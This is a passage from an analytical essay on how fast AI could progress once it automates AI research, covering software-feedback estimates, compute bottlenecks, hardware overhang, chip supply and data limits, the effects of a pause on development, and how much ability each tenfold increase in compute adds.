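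He imagines starting with the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times faster than a person and about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. He gets the factor of 50 by multiplying four guesses and rounding down from 60: three for working around the clock, five for thinking faster, two for better coordination and two for switching to cheaper models when the work allows. After a year, the company could run 20 million researchers at 200 times human speed. Part of the six orders of magnitude would also have gone into making each researcher more capable.

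Greenblatt describes the post as more speculative than his usual work. He also warns against counting the same acceleration twice. AI will already have sped up research before full automation, so a forecaster can't treat the pace of progress in the months just before that point as the ordinary rate and then multiply it by another large factor.

### The condition for runaway progress

Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Efficiency doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work.

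To double software, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). But when AI does the research, doubling software also doubles the research done each month. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly one, the doublings keep a steady rhythm. If *r* is above one, they come faster and faster, and Forethought calls the result a software intelligence explosion. Below one, they slow down.

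Forethought explains this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs then need four and a half months to write another eighteen. If each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. At that rate, an unlimited number of doublings would take eight months in total, so in practice something else would have to stop the process.

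A hundredfold gain takes between six and seven doublings. The table shows how long those doublings take if the first takes a month, which is Forethought's example for the point when AI has fully automated the research.

| *r* | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Time for a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 8 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 months |
| 1 | The same | 6.6 months |
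| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.1 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.6 months |

A hundredfold step can happen quickly without a runaway process. At an *r* of 0.7, progress slows throughout but starts so fast that the step still takes a year and a half. Whether *r* exceeds one matters more for larger steps. In the same model, achieving Greenblatt's six orders of magnitude in a year requires an *r* of about 1.1, and at 0.7 they would take about ninety years.

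Forethought estimates *r* by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth in research effort. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought then raises the estimate for AI, perhaps by up to a factor of two for techniques used on top of better training and by another factor of two for new abilities, and arrives at a range of one to four.

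Those upward adjustments are judgements, and the image-recognition data alone would allow a value above or below one. All the estimates also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so Forethought cuts its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where hardware stays fixed. In the table, a value of 0.5 corresponds to eight years and a value of 2 to three months.

Software can't improve forever on the same chips, so *r* must eventually fall, but the limit may be far away. Forethought expects that training the first AI able to automate the research will use orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that a hundredfold reduction is physically possible.

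### Whether experiments need more chips

AI research is largely experimental, and experiments require chips. A million automated researchers using the same data centre as a thousand human ones might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could plan the experiments better, but after that, harder problems would require more experiments than the chips could run. This is the main objection to the whole view, and Epoch AI has put it in economic terms.

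Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson replies, sets out the formula. Let *K* be the compute for experiments, *L* the amount of thinking that goes into research and *Y* the speed of software progress, all equal to one today. Giving the two inputs equal weight,

*Y* = (0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well thinking can replace compute. When ρ is negative, progress can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed, even with unlimited thinking. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six times today's speed. Epoch AI concluded that, at that value, a software explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

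The table also shows how fast algorithms would improve with a thousand times more thinking, and how long a hundredfold improvement would take at that rate, assuming algorithms now improve threefold a year. The times are optimistic because the table doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| ρ | Ceiling on speed | Speed with 1,000 times more thinking | Time for a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
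| −1 | 2× | 2× | 25 months |
| −0.4 | 6× | 5× | 10 months |
| −0.2 | 32× | 10× | 5 months |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 18× | 3 months |
| 0 | None | 32× | 1.6 months |

Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Economists' estimates of ρ come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but forecasting an intelligence explosion requires extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. Their data also describe adding more workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight human AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

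Davidson also replies that researchers need experiments, and that compute is only the means of running them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Holding *K* fixed in the formula ignores this. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms never reduce the compute those need. Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though such experiments became scarcer, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

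That is good evidence that researchers can learn from small experiments, but weaker evidence about a world with fixed hardware, because the total compute for experiments grew throughout the decade. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's median of six unless new chips account for much of the difference. Davidson's 2023 model used a ρ of −0.5, though it also let hardware grow.

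Training runs could cause delays even if experiments did not. The largest runs take months, and a developer may need several generations of models to achieve a hundredfold gain. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, a developer could train a system with ten times more effective compute in a third of the time. Greenblatt also expects runs to get shorter, so that enough generations fit into the year. Training time would then delay the first few improvements more than the later ones.

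### Gains that depend on scale

An algorithm that saves compute in a small model may save none in a large one, and some of the best algorithms have an advantage only in large models. For both reasons, the historical rate is a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

In an invented example, a new network design saves nothing at 10^22 FLOP, but its advantage over the old design doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so at 10^26 FLOP it needs a sixteenth of the compute the old design does. If training compute grew fourfold a year, this one discovery would raise measured algorithmic efficiency about 1.5-fold a year without any further research. That contribution would stop once compute stopped growing. If the measured rate had been threefold a year, it would drop to about twofold, and a hundredfold gain would take nearly seven years instead of four.

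Forethought raises a related worry that each increase in compute may have given researchers new, easy ideas that work only at the new scale, in which case fixed hardware would end the supply. It treats this as an open question and suggests studying whether advances such as the transformer depended on hardware growth. There is some evidence that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one training method will perform at a larger scale is easier than telling which of several new methods will be best at full size.

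Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to many small changes, and a smaller share to breakthroughs like the transformer. This pattern favours automation, because current AI systems are good at finding small changes.

### How well AI uses experimental compute

The compute-bottleneck debate was mostly theoretical until *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much AI can learn from a given amount of experimenting. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. The model or person designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt.

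The main measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of two. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with it cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

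For a company whose chips limit its research, a multiplier of 2.3 is like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments of this kind. Four more doublings in a year would make the multiplier sixteen times as large. That would answer much of the objection about bottlenecks, if the trend continued and carried over to full-scale research.

Performance, measured by the models' final scores after all 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is improving no faster than before. A takeoff needs AI that keeps finding improvements after people would have run out, so the final scores may be the more relevant measure.

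The tasks were also easier than real research, because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a genuinely new component. The human submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

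One experiment bears directly on whether thinking can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. This raised the total cost by about half, and the model appeared to use its compute 1.38 times as efficiently. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

They then put their doubling time into two forecasting models and called the results naive extrapolations. The first was the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. With Kokotajlo's settings, the new doubling time raised the chance that better research judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last from 51 to 88 per cent. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The second was an economic model by Cunningham and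 colleagues, in which algorithmic progress in a fully automated laboratory became self-sustaining over most of the range those economists consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, progress became self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. The last few human jobs could therefore greatly affect how long the transition takes.

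### Evidence from inside a laboratory

AI has already started to speed up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, on an index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

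If an ordinary year brings a tenfold gain in effective compute, making two years of progress in one year would bring about a hundredfold gain. Anthropic would then have covered the distance in a year, with humans still directing the research. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it was.

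Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times faster. A twelvefold gain for individuals and only a twofold gain for the company would be consistent with a severe bottleneck, corresponding to a ρ of around −0.8 in the formula above. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and the polls cover only October, while the index covers a whole year.

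METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident of this. Outsiders can't check the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents contrary evidence from other companies, using data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 had projected.

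### Eighteen months

The AI Futures Project estimates that the whole takeoff would last a year and a half at full speed. It measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This starting point is earlier than Greenblatt's, because an AI that can write all the code may still be worse than people at choosing experiments.

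The figure is now a standard input to proposals for slowing AI down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that an unregulated laboratory would follow the eighteen-month path, and asks how much safety research could be done if a regulator allowed another twelve months. Gan says that the scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements instead of estimated parameters.

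The scenario also shows that an eighteen-month takeoff could require more chips as well as better AI. By the end, AI does research ten times as fast as at the start with the same compute. The laboratory's compute also doubles every six months, growing eightfold over the period. If quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed, as in an example Gan gives, the extra chips nearly triple the speed of research on top of the tenfold gain from better AI. A laboratory limited to its original chips would take longer.

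## The view that no spare hardware will be left

AI researchers, whether human or automated, make more progress with more chips. Some people doubt that many chips will be available when AI first reaches human level, because developers use hardware as soon as it is worthwhile. On this view, the first human-level AI will already strain the supply of chips, and anything bigger will have to wait until manufacturers make more.

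Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave an early version of this argument in a 2010 conference talk, which *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises. They ask whether the hardware or the software for human-level AI will arrive last. If hardware comes last, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine, perhaps the future equivalent of Google's servers. That will leave little computing power for more copies, so at first the number of copies can grow only as fast as new hardware appears. If software comes last, hardware will accumulate while researchers look for the missing ideas, and once they find them they can immediately run many copies, or bigger and faster versions.

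People who are optimistic about software progress should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth transition.

In 2010 the evidence suggested that software was limiting AI progress. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in order, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve what 1,000 people could in ten.

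Since then, the evidence has shifted towards hardware being the limiting factor. Scaling laws tied better models to more compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, that makes a gradual transition more likely. But they expected the transition to start at the pace of Moore's law, doubling about every eighteen months. OpenAI has been doubling its computing power about every six months, because it also spends more each year. A transition that is gradual in their sense could therefore now be quite fast.

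### Leaving money on the table

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum post, uses the same reasoning against Bostrom. It argues that his hardware overhang would require AI researchers to "leave money on the table". A team with a promising design would already be using the best hardware it could get, and would still have to wait for test results. It would be unlikely to spend years on primitive machines and then scale up just as it finished the design.

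The post also argues that extra hardware is useless until somebody finds a way to split the work among many processors running at once. That was a reasonable worry in 2018, but developers have since trained single models on 100,000 chips or more.

The point about money has held up better. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page still described demand as exceeding supply. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic had agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Companies would not pay these prices if idle chips were easy to find.

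There is also no big stockpile of older machines. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales have grown steadily at that rate, about 60 per cent of all AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old.

But chips that are already in use can also be made available. A laboratory can move chips from its other projects to one training run, and it can outbid other companies for theirs. The objection in the 2018 post doesn't account for either source of chips, and both turn out to be large.

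### What one training run uses

Most of a laboratory's research compute goes to work other than training the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final training runs was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's total came from a single model, whose training compute Denain and Wu could estimate only to within a factor of ten.

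OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference to serve customers in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Including that spending lowers the share for final runs to about 7 per cent of all its compute. In 2025 the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's split that year was similar, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. If final runs still take a tenth of R&D spending, they use about 5 per cent of a leading laboratory's compute over a year.

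These are shares of spending rather than of computation. Denain and Wu warn that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting between tests, so final runs' share of the FLOP actually performed is higher than their share of spending. Spending is still the better guide to how much chip time a laboratory could move to one big run, because it roughly tracks the hours of chip time used.

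A reserve of this kind seems to have built up after GPT-4. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that new methods for training models to reason could replace roughly nine tenths of the pretraining. It could have applied them to a bigger model, but that would have required more testing and more good training problems, and competition was pushing OpenAI to release something soon.

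So OpenAI kept its chips in use, but passed up a much larger training run because it had better uses for the chips. Epoch AI thinks that growth in training compute could therefore "come back with a vengeance". The example also suggests that the reserve is harder to use than the percentages imply. Many of the experiments are preparation for the next big run, so a laboratory that cancels them to free up chips risks wasting an enormous amount of compute on that run.

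### Other people's chips

Epoch AI measures computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and about 600,000 for xAI. It puts the number operating worldwide at about 16 million, or nine times what OpenAI had. Many of the chips outside these five labs are used to recommend videos and advertisements, or to run less advanced models.

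A laboratory with human-level AI could probably pay more for those chips than their present users can, because each chip would do more valuable work. Contracts and rival bidders would slow it down. But even if OpenAI obtained all of those chips, it would have only nine times as many as before.

This reserve is shrinking. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which the two biggest users together have a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. For them to keep quadrupling it, the industry's yearly investment would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Money is already getting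 tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that five of the largest technology companies were on course to be investing more than the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

### How long it takes to build more

Larger chip orders take longer to fill because the buyer runs into a new obstacle at each scale. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated these delays.

| Main obstacle | Size of the investment in compute | Delay |
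|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

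Each tenfold increase adds about a year. The leading laboratories are already far down the table. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost $40 billion a year, so a tenfold increase would bring it close to $400 billion a year.

Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of computing power soon, partly because investors would want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. Growth had not slowed by late 2026, when Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some projects have gone faster than the table suggests. xAI completed the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, and Quartz (2026) reports a target of 12 months for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre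 in late 2029 or 2030, but it has more recently projected that Hyperion will become the world's largest at the start of 2028.

The size of single sites matters because developers rarely spread a training run over several campuses. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 now holds the record, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI doesn't expect anything much bigger until the second half of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million. Hyperion should reach 3.7 million soon afterwards.

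An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 30 per cent of that. In a day, Colossus 2 could therefore supply

(1.1 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 could repeat it in 18 days. A run three times as large would take just under two months, one ten times as large about six months, and one a hundred times as large nearly five years. Hyperion could do the largest of these in 17 months. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently, so all of these times would be longer for it. They would triple if the chips ran at 10 per cent of peak speed instead of 30.

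### Whether there is enough data

A bigger run also needs more training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining run with as much compute as Grok 4 needs about 40 trillion tokens, nearly three times what Meta used for Llama 3. The best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so a run with three times Grok 4's compute needs about 70 trillion tokens, one with ten times needs about 130 trillion, and one with a hundred times needs about 400 trillion.

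Internet text is close to exhausted, so a laboratory could not count on quickly finding ten times as much good text. It could train on the same text several times, have existing models write more, or use video, but nobody can be sure that training on such material with a hundred times the compute would bring the gain that the scaling laws predict.

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text because the model produces its own attempts. But it needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and people have to design them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months, but no faster, partly because the supply of problems is limited. A human-level AI could presumably write many of the problems itself, so data is a less certain obstacle than chips, which have to be manufactured.

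### Three times, ten times, a hundred times

These figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly a laboratory could enlarge its biggest training run. Suppose it does 100 units of computing a year, 50 for customers and 50 for R&D, and that 5 of the R&D units go into a single training run. Suppose also that no run can last longer than six months. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027.

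A run three times as large takes 15 units. The chips that now do R&D can supply them in just under four months if every experiment stops. A run ten times as large takes 50 units, and those chips supply only 25 in six months, so the laboratory has to double its capacity first. If capacity quadruples each year, doubling takes six months, and the run takes another six. A run 100 times as large takes 500 units, so the laboratory needs 20 times as many chips before it can start.

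| Size of the new run | R&D chips only, capacity growing 4× a year | R&D chips only, capacity growing 2.5× a year | All the laboratory's chips, capacity growing 4× a year | Usual growth of the largest runs, 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 15 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| 100× | 32 months | 45 months | 26 months | 34 months |

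The first column uses OpenAI's recent growth rate. The second uses the rate at which the whole industry has been adding chips, which will apply once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of those chips. The third assumes that the laboratory also stops serving its customers and gives up the revenue that pays for its chips.

A laboratory can thus triple its largest run within months, even in a market without idle chips. If superhuman AI needs only two or three times as much compute as human-level AI, a shortage of hardware will hardly delay it. If it needs a hundred times as much, the surplus saves almost no time. Using R&D chips alone, the laboratory gets there in 32 months, instead of the 34 that ordinary growth of fivefold a year would take. If its chip supply grows only at the industry's rate of 2.5-fold a year, it takes longer than 34 months, because the largest runs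 can't keep growing fivefold a year on that supply.

Buying up the world's chips would not quite close the gap either. The laboratory would have nine times its present capacity, and if it devoted all of it to one run for six months, that run would use about 90 times as much compute as its old one.

The share of compute that now goes to the largest run is the least certain number. If final runs took 23 per cent of R&D compute, as at MiniMax, and all of that went to one model, tripling the run would take about nine months instead of four. If the largest run got only half of the 5 units, a tenfold increase would take six months. The table also assumes that chips at different sites can work on one model and that factories can supply 20 times as many chips within a few years, so the times for a hundredfold run are probably too short. They could instead be too long, mainly because algorithms may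 improve.

### Racing ahead and pausing

Some people have used the overhang argument to claim that developing AI quickly is safer. They argue that a pause is dangerous because hardware accumulates in the meantime. If the smartest AIs always need a large part of the world's computing power, no single discovery can suddenly release thousands of very fast ones, and people have time to adapt. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for his company to move fast.

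Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, and they call his reason an excuse. In early 2024 he was trying to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Whatever his motives, the argument has a weakness, because it assumes that hardware would grow anyway, when rapid progress in AI attracts the money that pays for new chips. AI computing power grew fastest on record in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when quarterly additions were increasing at a rate of about sixfold per year.

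A defender of racing could answer that developers use new chips immediately, so no surplus forms. They may do so for a larger training run, but when the run ends, the same hardware could still run many copies of the trained model. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect threshold effects to make the change abrupt even if AI has been using most of the world's hardware all along.

Their more basic objection, which has little to do with hardware, is that nobody knows how to make an AI that robustly cares about what its designers want. They see no reason why building AIs sooner would solve this problem, and they doubt that confronting people with smarter and smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach engineers the necessary discipline.

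The claim that a pause builds an overhang is stronger. Developers won't choose to forgo profitable training runs, but a law that limits training runs would force them to. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times larger after a two-year pause, 16 times after three years and almost 100 times after five.

A ban on larger models might slow the supply of new chips, because it would remove one of the main reasons for buying them. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and at that rate a dollar would buy only 3.7 times as much computing after five years. The actual surplus would probably be bigger, because developers would still need chips to serve customers with their existing models.

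A burst of progress would also require a sudden end to the restriction. AI Impacts says this could happen if, for example, the restriction expired without renewal, a court struck it down, or a rival country's success alarmed the government. To avoid a burst, it suggests raising the limit gradually, or requiring safety tests of large models instead of setting a limit. It also notes that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, create no overhang.

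After a pause, developers would have to catch up on the preparation that large training runs need. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. The weaker it would have been, the less a paused laboratory could gain from chips alone. OpenAI had enough chips for a larger run when it trained GPT-5 but judged that it lacked the time and data, which is some evidence that compute without preparation is less useful than it seems. But a laboratory could do much of that preparation during a pause if the rules allowed small experiments.

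*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 post, objects that people who raise this issue often don't make clear what they are claiming. Some mean that a pause would do more harm than good, while others mean only that it would help less than it appears to, since faster progress afterwards would use up part of the time gained. The second claim is much easier to defend, because the first requires showing that the burst of progress after a pause does more damage than the extra years prevent. AI Impacts does think that rapid progress would be especially bad close to very dangerous systems, when time for safety work is most valuable.

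*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the eighteen-month takeoff scenario to a laboratory that pauses development of stronger models. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the laboratory reaches every later level of ability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. After a two-year pause, it has 16 times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research at each later level goes four times as fast.

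Gan mainly asks whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause. In the example, one country is six months behind the other. It would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement on the first day, but less than six if it waited two years, because it would have many more chips by then. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for closer inspection. After about 19 months, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to almost 32 months.

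Both are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to stop at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's assumptions, which use figures meant only as illustrations, a laboratory would have about 1,000 times the compute and 32 times the research speed by the end of those five years. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured in October, it would have about 100 times the compute and 10 times the research speed.

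The same model includes a benefit from waiting, because safety research continues during the pause. Each year of research cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If governments also restricted the supply of chips during the pause, that benefit would remain and later progress would not be so fast. Sandberg raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law in 2010, but doubted that anyone would want to.

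## What ten times more compute buys near and above human level

A laboratory that reaches human-level AI could probably train a successor on three times as much compute within months, but it would need two or three years to use a hundred times as much. Whether tripling compute would be enough to reach superhuman AI depends on how much ability it adds. Forecasters usually express this gain per tenfold increase in compute, and their estimates differ by a factor of five or more.

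### Placing AI on a human scale

The estimates need a scale that covers both people and machines. The most common unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person one SD above average does better than 84 per cent of people, and a person two SDs above does better than 98 per cent. On an IQ test, one SD is 15 points.

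Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research converts standard deviations (SDs) into ranks within a profession of two million people. One SD above the median is about 300,000th place, two is 50,000th, three is 2,700th and four is 63rd. Five SDs is slightly better than the best person in the profession. For higher levels, Greenblatt imagines choosing the best person from many copies of the Earth, about 500 for six SDs and 400,000 for seven.

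In games such as chess and Go, Elo ratings put people and programs on the same scale. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a person would need to do them. Task length has no upper limit, but it doesn't directly show how a model ranks among people.

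### Exams and competitions

Greenblatt's best guess is that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs), though he warns that the error bars are huge. Most of his evidence comes from exams that both people and OpenAI's models have taken. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and by 0.5 on the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT. Its lead was 1.0 on the quantitative part and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and 1.9 on a calculus exam for advanced high-school students.

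These gains average 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute. The individual exams imply gains from 0.3 to 1.9 SDs. Greenblatt wants to predict ranks among research scientists, who are a different group from SAT takers, and he acknowledges that mixing the two groups is messy.

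OpenAI's first reasoning models gained about as much. On the AIME mathematics exam and on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt considers a similar ratio plausible between o1-preview and o1.

But these ratios describe only reinforcement learning compute. A commenter pointed out that if o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining, o1's would have used about a tenth as much and o1-preview's about a hundredth. Total training compute would then have only doubled from o1-preview to o3 while ability rose by two SDs, a slope of nearly 7 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt replied that his figure was probably only a mild underestimate, because reinforcement learning drives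 most of the improvement on such tasks. A slope of 7 would have been temporary anyway, because once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of total compute, scaling it up further raises the total substantially.

Another commenter used a virology test that ranks models against human experts. From GPT-4 Turbo to o3, the best score rose from the 43rd percentile to the 94th, a gain of about 0.9 SDs a year. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, that is also about 0.9 SDs per tenfold increase in compute.

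Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 SDs is for the period after AI has automated AI research, and he suspects the present slope is lower. He also assumes that the same tenfold gain in efficiency allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast. If developers put the whole gain into ability, he would expect perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs.

### Go and other board games

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, improved much faster than this. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, its rating rose from 2400, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player, to 4000, somewhat above the best human. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of about 1.9 SDs for slightly less than three times the compute, or over 4 SDs per tenfold increase.

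Greenblatt lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4 because the curve of a single run can be misleading. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a network late in training, which can raise its score quickly, and the network may be the wrong size for a short run. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. Greenblatt also thinks the slope might be closer to 1 if the program didn't search through possible moves before choosing one.

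Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models rather than relying on one run. The models played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On every board size, the best rating achieved with a given amount of compute rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until the models played perfectly. By the Elo formula, a player with three times its opponent's compute should win about 80 per cent of games, and one with a hundred times as much should win 99.7 per cent.

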